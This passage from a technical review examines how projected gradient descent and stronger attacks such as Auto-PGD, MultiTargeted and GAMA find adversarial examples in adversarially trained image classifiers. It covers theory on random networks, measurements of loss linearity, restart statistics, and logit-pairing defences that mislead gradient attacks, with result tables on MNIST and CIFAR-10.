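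The function σ is softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The weights are random, as they are before training. Each entry of $w_r$ comes from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, and each $a_r$ is $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ with equal probability. The loss is the squared error $(y-f)^2$. The perturbation ball is an l2 ball of radius ε, and the attack starts at a point drawn uniformly from it. Deng and his co-authors also assume that the error $|y-f|$ stays between two positive constants throughout the ball.

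The theorem also requires the width $m$ to be at least of order $d^{5/2}$, the radius ε to be below a threshold of order $(\ln m)^{-2}$, and the step size η to be below both ε² and a threshold of order $(\ln m)^{-2}$. Then, with high probability, the attack needs at most on the order of $\eta^{-2}$ steps to reach a point on the surface of the ball that is within order $\sqrt{\eta}$ of a local maximum.

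These conditions are far from practice. For MNIST, $784^{5/2}$ is about 17 million hidden units, up to an unspecified constant, while the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had a layer of 1,024. At a width of 17 million, $(\ln m)^{-2}$ is about 0.0036. If ε has that value, η must be below 0.000013, and $\eta^{-2}$ is about six billion steps, while the 2017 attack on MNIST took 40. The unknown constants could change these figures a great deal. Deng and colleagues see the theorem as a partial explanation of the attack's speed, but it guarantees only that the number of steps is polynomial.

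The proof follows one run of the attack. Inside the ball, the gradient of the network's output never gets close to zero, and the output's curvature is at most of order $\ln m$. Every step that stays inside therefore raises the loss by at least an amount proportional to η. The loss has an upper limit, so the run must eventually reach the surface.

Once on the surface, the run moves along it until the gradient is perpendicular to it. Such a point can be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, unless ε is small. Suppose the gradient points straight outwards and has length $G$. Over a short distance $s$ along the surface, the sphere curves inwards by about $s^2/(2\varepsilon)$, which lowers the loss by about $G s^2/(2\varepsilon)$. If the curvature of the loss is at most $M$, it can raise the loss by at most $M s^2/2$. When $G/\varepsilon$ is larger than $M$, the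 loss therefore falls in every direction along the surface, and the point is a local maximum. By the same argument, the point is a local minimum if the gradient points straight inwards.

A run that starts in the interior does not get stuck near one of these minima, because the gradient of the output has almost the same direction everywhere in a small ball. The run roughly follows this direction and reaches the surface on the side where the maxima are.

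Deng and his co-authors also prove that below another threshold for ε the surface has only one local maximum. PGD then finds the global maximum with high probability, so all restarts end at the same place. This is close to the linear case, but with a round ball instead of a box. Deng and his co-authors suggest that the maxima move closer together as ε shrinks, and that this partly explains the similar losses found in 2017. It does not explain the distances, since the 2017 end points were nearly at right angles. The argument about saddles also depends on a curved surface, but the sides of the l-infinity ball are flat.

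The theorem covers random weights, but the 2017 experiments attacked trained networks. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of training on a small convolutional network that separates odd from even MNIST digits. They started the attack near bad critical points, where the loss is low. They call these points local maxima because the attack minimises the negative of the loss. After a few epochs of adversarial training, the attack still escaped these points easily when the inputs were small in scale. After many epochs, escaping was significantly harder, especially for larger-scale inputs.

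The researchers had expected adversarial examples to take longer to find as training goes on. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, so it shrinks as the network learns. The shrinking matters less for the usual l-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient. The experiment also started at deliberately bad points, so it does not show how often a random restart would get stuck.

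### Random ReLU networks of any fixed depth

Softplus is smooth, but the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly where a ReLU switches on or off. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that random ReLU networks are still close to linear around any given input if they have a fixed number of sufficiently wide layers. Earlier proofs covered two-layer networks and networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before.

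When the input changes, some units switch on or off, and each switch alters the gradient. Bartlett and his co-authors write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer. In a wide random layer, few units are close enough to zero for a small input change to switch them, so each term stays small compared with the gradient.

A single step along the gradient can therefore flip the sign of the network's output. Relative to the length of the input, the necessary step is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ times a constant that grows with depth. For 784 pixels, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 3.6%. This result requires limited depth. If the number of layers grows polynomially with $d$, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so an attack can hardly change it.

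The result helps explain why first-order attacks succeed at all, but it is less informative about the inner maximisation. It concerns l2 changes just large enough to flip the output, whereas the corners of the MNIST box are almost as far from an image as the most similar digit with a different label. The proof also requires extreme width. The narrowest layer must have at least $(C\ell \ln d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer and $C = 1$, that is more than 10^780 units. Exponents like this usually come from the method of proof, so real networks may well be close to linear at ordinary widths, but the theorem does not show this.

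Andriushchenko and Flammarion have a related result about gradient alignment in random networks with a single convolutional layer. Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball of radius ε around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and 0 if the gradients are perpendicular. With enough filters and image patches, the alignment of a random network is at least 0.5 for any ε, and it is close to 1 when ε is small compared with the pixel values. They measured an alignment of 0.85 on a deeper CIFAR-10 network before training.

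Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep this nearly linear behaviour. For adversarially trained ones, there are several measurements.

### How linear trained networks are inside the ball

One direct measure is the largest error that a linear approximation makes anywhere in the ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define it as

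$$\gamma = \max_{\delta \in S} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x) \right|.$$

For wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10, so the loss was far from linear. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1.

A small γ would tightly limit how far the restarts' losses can be below the true maximum. The linear approximation has its maximum at the FGSM corner, where the true loss is at most γ lower. The true loss anywhere in the ball is at most γ above the approximation's maximum. FGSM's loss is therefore within 2γ of the true maximum, or within 0.2 when γ is 0.1. If PGD reaches at least the same loss, it is at least as close.

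But Qin and colleagues estimated γ with a 50-step gradient search. If PGD misses an isolated peak in the ball when maximising the loss, a similar search may also miss it when maximising the error. The measured γ is therefore only a lower bound, and it shows that the surface is nearly linear in the regions that gradient methods reach.

Comparing one-step and many-step attacks is another way to test linearity, since on a linear loss the extra steps gain nothing. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, made this comparison on a CIFAR-10 network before and after they fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, with ε = 4/255:

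| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Under PGD, 7 steps | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

After fine-tuning, 20 steps lowered the accuracy by only about four percentage points more than a single step did. The team says the more robust network is in one sense easier to fool, because simple attacks work almost as well as elaborate ones. At ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues found a larger gap of about ten points on their PGD-trained network. The networks differ, but the linear approximation should be worse in a box twice as wide.

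Gradient alignment shows how linearity carries over to individual pixels. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM adversarial training at ε = 8/255. For about the first 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times that under FGSM, and alignment reached 0.95. Then training failed within one epoch and alignment fell to 0.05.

On a well-aligned network, restarts can end at different corners and still have nearly equal losses that are close to optimal. If the components of the two gradients follow a joint normal distribution, a cosine of 0.95 between them means that about 10% of their signs differ, or about 310 of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Most of these pixels have small gradients, so an attack that gets their signs wrong loses only 5% of the gain that the linear approximation predicts. With a cosine of 0.05, 48% of the signs differ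 and the attack loses 95% of the predicted gain.

But two corners that differ at 10% of the pixels form an angle of only 37 degrees. The angles reported in 2017 were close to 90 degrees, which would require many free pixels or a much less linear loss. Mądry and his co-authors did not report angles separately for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it is unclear how large the conflict is.

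Alignment describes how easy the search is, not how robust the network is. Durgule measured the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps, a related quantity, on Fashion-MNIST and found similar values for two adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

The loss an attacker can gain also depends on the size of the gradient. In the linear case, the gain for a given ε is proportional to the gradient's l1 norm. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured this norm on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, the average was 3,892 with ordinary training and 37 with adversarial training, so the predicted gain for the same ε was about 100 times smaller with adversarial training. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it was about 50 times smaller.

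They then trained a Swin transformer on unperturbed pictures only, with a penalty on this norm. Under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained Swin transformer. The penalty controls the gradient only at the original picture. If that gradient poorly predicted how the loss changes in the rest of the ball, AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not rely on gradients, would probably have found far more adversarial examples.

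This evidence does not carry over to every network. The Swin transformer uses smooth activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, its accuracy on clean images dropped sharply and its robustness barely improved. With GELU, a smooth alternative, the same architecture became about as robust as with adversarial training.

### Curvature in a few directions

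The toy model's loss is equally curved in all 784 directions, unlike the loss of measured networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature on CIFAR-10 with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its 3,072 eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, they estimated the eigenvalues by comparing gradients a short distance apart. Averaged over 100 test images, only a few eigenvalues were large, and fine-tuning on adversarial examples greatly reduced them.

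The most curved direction was also close to the gradient direction, with an average cosine between them of 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02. So on the fine-tuned network, much of the curvature lies along the direction the attack follows first.

If only a few directions matter, restarts may reach similar losses without any averaging, because they all begin at almost the same place along those directions and climb the same way. A random start hardly moves an image along any one fixed direction. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the typical displacement is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.018, whereas a run can end as much as 1.7 away along a direction that involves all pixels equally. Tashiro and colleagues found only small differences between the logits of uniform random starts, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the end points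 would share most of the changes that raise the loss and differ mainly in pixels that are free or weak.

Averaging many end points could distinguish this account from the toy model. In the toy model, the average of many end points is a change of about +0.05 at every pixel, with a loss of about 6, far below the 261 of a random point. If the restarts share a common climb, their average keeps the shared part and should still have a high loss. Mądry and his co-authors examined only the lines between pairs of end points, which can't distinguish the two accounts because both predict that the midpoint of a pair has a higher loss than a random point.

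## What more restarts and other gradient attacks find on adversarially trained networks

Because the local maxima that PGD found had similar loss values, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attacks using only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better ones. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. Other researchers have since attacked the team's networks with more varied starting points, other losses and other step sizes.

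### The conjecture and the 2017 evidence

Mądry's team compared the idea to modern cryptography, which assumes an attacker limited to polynomial computing time. The team limited the attacker's information instead, because theorists don't yet know how much computation many machine learning problems require. First-order methods solve most optimisation problems in machine learning, including training networks, so the team considered first-order attacks universal in practice.

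The analogy is loose. A polynomial time limit covers every algorithm that runs fast enough, whatever information it uses, but the conjecture leaves out attacks that work without gradients, some of which need little computation. The conjecture also sets no limit on the number of steps or restarts and doesn't say how much better a maximum must be to count as significantly better, so no single experiment can refute it. Experiments can still test whether other first-order attacks reach a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD and whether they fool the network on more images. Most later work addresses only how many images are fooled.

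The team's own evidence was that networks trained on PGD examples also resisted other attacks. The table gives the accuracies of the two main networks, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | – | – | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD on the margin loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| MNIST | PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
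| MNIST | PGD towards a target class | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| MNIST | PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | – | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 7 | 1 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD on the margin loss | 30 | 1 | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 20 | 1 | 45.8% |

Attacks that used the gradients of a separately trained copy of the network were much weaker, leaving accuracy of at least 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

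On MNIST, increasing the attack from 40 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and took 2.5 times the computation. Using 20 starts instead of one lowered it by 2.8 points and took 20 times the computation. On CIFAR-10, going from the 7 steps used in training to 20 lowered the accuracy by 4.2 points, and the team reports that other settings made no significant difference. They also released code and invited the public to attack an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 network, to see whether anyone could lower the accuracy further.

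### Why small differences in loss matter

Restarts can miss adversarial examples even when the histogram of final losses is narrow. If each restart on an image succeeds with probability 0.001, the earlier formula, $1-(1-q)^N$, gives a 2% chance of at least one success in 20 restarts and over a 99.99% chance in 10,000. An evaluator who uses 20 restarts would almost always count such an image as robust.

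This image would not stand out in the histogram. If the restarts' final margin losses, which are positive when the image is misclassified, follow a normal distribution, a success rate of 0.1% means that zero lies 3.1 standard deviations above the average loss. If a slightly better attack raises the average by one standard deviation, the success rate rises to 1.8%, and at least one of 20 restarts succeeds 31% of the time. A gain this small would hardly count as a significantly better maximum, but it can determine whether the evaluator finds an adversarial example.

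Images like this can also make an evaluation look finished too early. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images each have a success rate of 0.001 per restart. Going from 10 to 20 restarts would fool the network on only about one more of them, so the measured accuracy would seem to have settled. With 10,000 restarts, it would fall by about another percentage point.

### Starting points with different logits

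Choosing better starting points can make rare successes more common. Uniform random starts are very different in pixel space, but the network gives them nearly the same logits. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) argue in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* that this makes PGD get stuck in similar local optima. To avoid this, they use the two-step initialisation described earlier, which pushes each restart towards a randomly chosen combination of logits before the attack begins.

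They illustrated the problem with one CIFAR-10 image and an adversarially trained ResNet-18, restarting each version of the attack 100 times. The uniform starts all had a margin loss of around −1, and most runs from them ended below zero and so failed. The diversified starts covered a much wider range of losses, and runs from them found adversarial examples. On this image, similar final losses reflected the choice of starting points as well as the shape of the loss surface. The researchers picked this single image, so it doesn't show how common such images are.

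Their measurements on 100 images are more informative, and they include the distances between end points that the 2017 paper left out:

| Average over pairs of runs | Uniform starts | Their end points | Diversified starts | Their end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 distance between images | 1.42 | 1.15 | 2.18 | 1.30 |
| Distance between logits | 0.38 | 0.57 | 6.41 | 1.09 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

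The distance of 1.42 between uniform starts matches the value of 1.4 calculated earlier for two random points in the CIFAR-10 box. The end points, however, were closer together than the starts. If every pixel had ended at an edge of its range, a distance of 1.15 would mean that two end points differed in only about 340 of the 3,072 pixel values, or 11%, and the angle between the perturbations would be about 39 degrees. For an angle of 90 degrees, each perturbation would need a length of about 0.81. That is shorter than a random start, which has a typical length of 1.0, even though PGD usually pushes pixels outwards. (These figures ignore clipping.)

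The end points on this network were probably not at right angles, unlike those Mądry and colleagues found on theirs, which fits a nearly linear loss better. By the same calculation as before, a cosine of 0.94 between gradients means that about 11% of their signs differ. This agrees with the share of differing pixel values that the distance implies. It also supports the idea that restarts on adversarially trained networks climb in mostly the same direction.

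The average distance between the logits of diversified starts fell from 6.41 to 1.09 during the attack, so even very different starts led to fairly similar outputs. The remaining difference was still enough to make the attack somewhat stronger on the public challenge networks, though each restart took two extra steps.

### Losses that aim at a wrong label

The cross-entropy gradient combines the gradients of all the logits. One can rearrange the formula that Croce and Hein give for it as

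$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left( \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y \right).$$

The attack lowers the true logit and raises every wrong logit in proportion to its current probability. If two wrong classes are about equally probable and lie in different directions, the attack may move towards both without reaching either. The margin loss targets only the wrong class that currently has the highest logit, but that class may be out of reach within the ball.

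Gowal and colleagues propose MultiTargeted, an attack that gives each restart a single wrong class $t$ and maximises $z_t - z_y$. For a linear classifier, this difference is linear in the pixels, so gradient ascent always reaches its maximum in the ball. One restart per wrong class is therefore enough to find an adversarial example if there is one. In the earlier one-pixel example, MultiTargeted raises the success rate with two restarts from 75% to 100%. Gowal and colleagues also give a harder example in which ordinary PGD succeeds only 25% of the time.

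The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and the researchers constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better. The approach also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, although an attacker can limit it to the classes with the highest logits.

Sriramanan and co-authors tried to get the same benefit from a single run. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020), they maximise

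$$-f_y(\tilde{x}) + \max_{j \neq y} f_j(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \left\| f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) \right\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities, $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ the perturbed one. The first two terms are a margin loss on probabilities. The last term rewards any change in the output, and its gradient puts more weight on the classes whose probabilities have already changed a lot. This smooths the surface and gives the attack an early direction. The weight λ then shrinks to zero, so at the end the attack maximises the margin alone. The attack, called GAMA, starts from a random corner of the box.

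They compared attacks of 100 steps on published CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows four of them. Auto-PGD appears with the cross-entropy loss and with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Because of this division, rescaling all the logits doesn't affect an attack on the DLR loss.

| Network and training | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | GAMA | GAMA, 5 restarts |
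|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | 61.86% | 61.81% | 60.85% | 59.81% | 59.65% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 55.60% | 55.30% | 54.18% | 53.29% | 53.17% |
| ResNet-50, PGD examples | 53.49% | 51.78% | 53.03% | 50.04% | 49.81% |
| ResNet-18, one-step examples | 46.42% | 45.96% | 46.95% | 43.85% | 43.65% |

With the same number of steps, GAMA lowered accuracy by 2.05 to 3.45 points more than PGD did. Running it five times instead of once gained at most another 0.23 points on these networks, so better directions helped far more than extra restarts. Some of the gain comes from the margin loss itself, since Sriramanan and colleagues also found that it did better than cross-entropy without the extra term.

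No single loss is best for every network. In the table, Auto-PGD did better with DLR on the first two networks and with cross-entropy on the other two. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reports that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss within a single run lowered the accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and switching to DLR lowered it by a further 1.39 points on average.

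Attacks that must produce a particular wrong label usually use a margin loss that compares the target class with its strongest rival. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, noticed that pushing down the strongest rival can lift another one above the target, and the two then alternate as the strongest rival. On one defended network, this happened at least ten times at some perturbation size for 226 of 512 images. Their minimal-difference loss adds up the amounts by which all rivals exceed the target, so the attack pushes them down together.

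With this loss, Auto-PGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples on average, depending on the dataset and network. These are increases in the number of successful attacks on a chosen class, so one can't subtract them from robust accuracy. A second change lets the perturbation leave the ball during the search but gradually penalises it for doing so. A version of this attack that accepts any wrong label had an advantage of 0.3% to 2% on CIFAR-10.

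The attacks also found different sets of adversarial examples. On one network at ε = 16/255, constrained gradient descent succeeded in an average of 308 out of 10,000 attempts where Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed, and failed in 164 where Auto-PGD succeeded. Using two attacks together can therefore find more adversarial examples than using either alone, even when their accuracies are similar.

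### Higher loss and more misclassified images

These results don't show that PGD misses higher maxima of the cross-entropy loss, because most of the attacks maximise a different loss. An adversarial example can have a lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified point, so MultiTargeted or GAMA may succeed at a point with a lower cross-entropy than the one where PGD failed. In that case, PGD would have maximised the cross-entropy as intended, and the conjecture about local maxima would still hold even though its practical conclusion was wrong.

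Croce and Hein ran a better test, which kept the loss fixed and changed only the optimiser. They used adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from two research groups, including Mądry's. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes and compared it with Auto-PGD on 1,000 test images. Auto-PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy at every number of steps they tried, while PGD levelled off at lower values whatever its step size. The loss at which PGD levels off therefore depends partly on the optimiser, and other first-order attacks can find somewhat higher losses.

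Auto-PGD also gave a lower robust accuracy in almost every case, but a higher average loss does not guarantee this. The average includes images that the network already misclassifies. Raising the loss on such an image from 5 to 8 increases the average without producing another error, while a much smaller increase on an image near the decision boundary can change the predicted label.

### Step sizes and cycles

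Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and adds some of the previous movement to each new step. It checks its progress on a fixed schedule, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since then. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. This schedule lets the attack explore the box with large steps before it refines the best point with smaller ones.

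Croce and Hein measured how much this schedule helps on 43 defended networks. The comparison is with their best version of ordinary PGD, which also used momentum:

| Loss | PGD with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The schedule lowered the average accuracy by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by more than four. The average includes several networks with masked gradients, which probably makes the effect of changing the loss larger than it would be on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

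A fixed step size can make PGD move back and forth between the same points. Suppose the loss peaks when one pixel is changed by 0.13, the current change is 0.10 and the step size is 0.1. The attack increases the change to 0.20, past the peak, and the next step returns it to 0.10. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, trace the problem to the sign function. Taking the sign is the same as dividing each pixel's gradient by its absolute value, so the steps don't shrink as the gradient does.

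Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, looked for cycles over the whole image. PGD's next step depends only on its current point, so once it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same sequence forever. If none of those points fools the classifier, the run can stop without affecting the result.

They ran up to 1,000 steps on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network, PGD began to alternate between two points after 845 steps. The cosine between successive gradient signs settled near 0.7, so the sign kept flipping for about 15% of the pixel values, or about 460 of them. Other runs fell into cycles of four or more points. Stopping at the first cycle saved about 90% of the steps on most of the ImageNet networks and over 95% on some CIFAR networks,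 but less than 2% on two others.

These cycles show that the loss can level off without the attack reaching a local maximum. Longer runs often add little because extra steps achieve nothing once a failed run has entered a cycle, and successful attacks needed a median of three steps on most networks. Restarting from a new random point after each cycle helped only slightly, lowering accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR networks with a limit of 500 steps per image.

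Doldo and colleagues also claim that ordinary PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but their figures for Auto-PGD look unreliable. On the Wide ResNet trained with extra unlabelled data, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD after 500 steps over five starts. Croce and Hein measured 61.74% on the same network with a single run of 100 steps, and Sriramanan and colleagues measured 61.81%. More steps and more starts should not leave the accuracy over seven points higher. PGD is ahead by similarly large gaps on three other networks in the comparison, while the two attacks are within about 1.2 points of each other on the remaining three.

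### The strongest attacks on the 2017 networks

Results on the challenge networks can be compared across papers. The networks' accuracies without an attack, 98.53% on MNIST and 87.14% on CIFAR-10, are slightly lower than those in the 2017 tables, so small differences from those tables may come from the networks. Tashiro and colleagues reported the results for diversified starts and the matching uniform starts, Gowal and colleagues reported those for tuned PGD and MultiTargeted, and Croce and Hein reported the rest.

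| Attack | CIFAR-10: steps × runs | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST: steps × runs | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, uniform starts | 20 × 20 | 46.03% | 40 × 20 | 90.31% |
| PGD, diversified starts | 22 × 20 | 44.32% | 42 × 20 | 90.06% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 × 1 | 44.75% | 100 × 1 | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR with nine target classes | 100 × 9 | 44.28% | 100 × 9 | 90.57% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 5,000 queries | 53.10% | 5,000 queries | 88.56% |
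| AutoAttack | Four attacks | 44.04% | Four attacks | 88.50% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 44.51% | 1,000 × 1,800 | 88.21% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 44.03% | 1,000 × 1,800 | 88.36% |
| Tuned PGD, diversified starts | 160 × 20 | 43.99% | 1,050 × 1,000 | 88.13% |

On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack in the table reduced accuracy to 43.99%, about 1.8 points below the strongest 2017 result. Nearly all of this improvement could be achieved with little computation. One run of Auto-PGD reached 44.75%, and tuned PGD needed 1,800 times as many steps to reach 44.51%. With the same number of steps as tuned PGD, MultiTargeted found adversarial examples for about 48 more of the 10,000 test images. Diversified starts then matched MultiTargeted with about one fifty-sixth of the steps. Tashiro and colleagues' tuned attack took first place on the challenge's public leaderboards for both networks when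 they submitted it in 2020.

Several first-order attacks thus ended within about half a point of one another on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for the practical part of the conjecture on this network, provided that "PGD" means a well-tuned version with suitable starts and losses. Gowal and colleagues report that the standard version, which uses cross-entropy, gradient signs and a fixed step of about ε/10, was suboptimal on every network and dataset they had tested over a year.

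The MNIST network is harder for gradient attacks. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores, reduced accuracy to 88.56% with 5,000 queries per image, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. The gradient attacks in the table that found more adversarial examples than Square Attack used over a million steps per image. Tashiro and colleagues' tuned attack consistently beat the previous best result only after 1,000 restarts, so some digits probably have adversarial examples that only a small fraction of restarts reach.

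The conjecture doesn't cover Square Attack because the attack uses no gradients. But Square Attack does weaken the cryptographic analogy, since an attacker with limited computing time could use random search instead. On this network, a low-compute gradient attack can fail on about 200 digits that a low-compute attack without gradients succeeds on. For this reason, AutoAttack includes Square Attack along with FAB and two versions of Auto-PGD, and counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Determining how many adversarial examples even this combination misses requires complete verifiers.

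### Results on other defended networks

The gap between PGD and stronger attacks varies widely with the training method. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six CIFAR-10 defences published in 2019, with 20 uniform starts and with 20 diversified starts. Switching from uniform to diversified starts lowered the accuracy of five defences by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The sixth, which trains the network on perturbations that scatter its internal features, fell from 56.49% to 39.52%. Going from one uniform start to 20 had lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 points, so adding uniform restarts gave little indication of how much further a stronger attack could lower it.

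AutoAttack produced the same kind of split. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 networks without random components. It lowered accuracy to more than 10 percentage points below the published figure on 13 of them, including eight where the gap was more than 30 points. On many of the others, mostly trained with variants of adversarial training, the gap was less than five points. One network had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% in its original evaluation, which used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, so a sufficiently thorough gradient attack had already found adversarial examples for about as many images.

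PGD remains close to stronger attacks on many newer networks. Doldo and colleagues found that 1,000 steps of PGD came within one percentage point of RobustBench's AutoAttack results on all but one of five ImageNet networks. Two of the five were large models, and at ε = 4/255 PGD reduced accuracy to 59.27% on the Swin-L transformer and 58.15% on the ConvNeXt-L. PGD and AutoAttack differed by up to three points on CIFAR-10 and up to seven on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet box is half as wide per pixel as the CIFAR box, which should make the loss inside it closer to linear and the choice of attack less important. The number of classes can't fully explain the differences, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-100 has only 100.

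## Networks whose restart losses are widely spread

The narrow 2017 histograms came from networks trained on ordinary images or on PGD examples. Other training methods can produce networks on which a run's final loss depends heavily on its starting point. On these networks, PGD with the usual settings misses most of the adversarial examples, so the networks wrongly appear robust.

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

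The best-documented cases come from a family of defences that three researchers at Google Brain proposed. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to the training loss that pulls the logits of two images towards each other. For a pair $x$ and $x'$ with logits $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \left\| f(x) - f(x') \right\|_2^2,$$

where λ sets its strength. In adversarial logit pairing, $x'$ is an adversarial example made from $x$. In clean logit pairing, $x$ and $x'$ are two random training images, usually from different classes.

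Clean logit pairing began as a control experiment to test the penalty without adversarial examples. To the team's surprise, it gave high accuracy under PGD on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising logit size directly, which they called logit squeezing. This gave even higher accuracy on MNIST. Both methods take little extra computation because they need no attack during training.

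Small logits alone should not stop PGD. If every logit shrinks by the same factor, the gradient of the margin loss shrinks too but keeps its signs, so the attack takes the same steps. The training must also have changed the shape of the loss.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, plotted the loss on two-dimensional slices through test images, along random directions that change every pixel by the same amount. On an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, the slices contained many local maxima. An attack with small steps can get stuck on the nearest one. This may explain why PGD fails, but a local maximum in a slice may not be one in all 784 dimensions.

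### 10,000 restarts on MNIST

Mosbach's team trained eight MNIST networks of the same architecture by different methods, and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images at ε = 0.3. The default attack, which Kannan and her co-authors had used, takes 40 steps of 0.01 from one random start. The tuned attack takes 200 steps of 0.196. The team ran it from one start and from 10,000, counting an image as robust only if every run failed. They also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points.

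| Training | No attack | SPSA | Default PGD, 1 start | Tuned PGD, 1 start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half adversarial images | 99.1% | 92.7% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
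| Half adversarial images, with pairing | 98.3% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| All adversarial images | 98.9% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| All adversarial images, with pairing | 98.4% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

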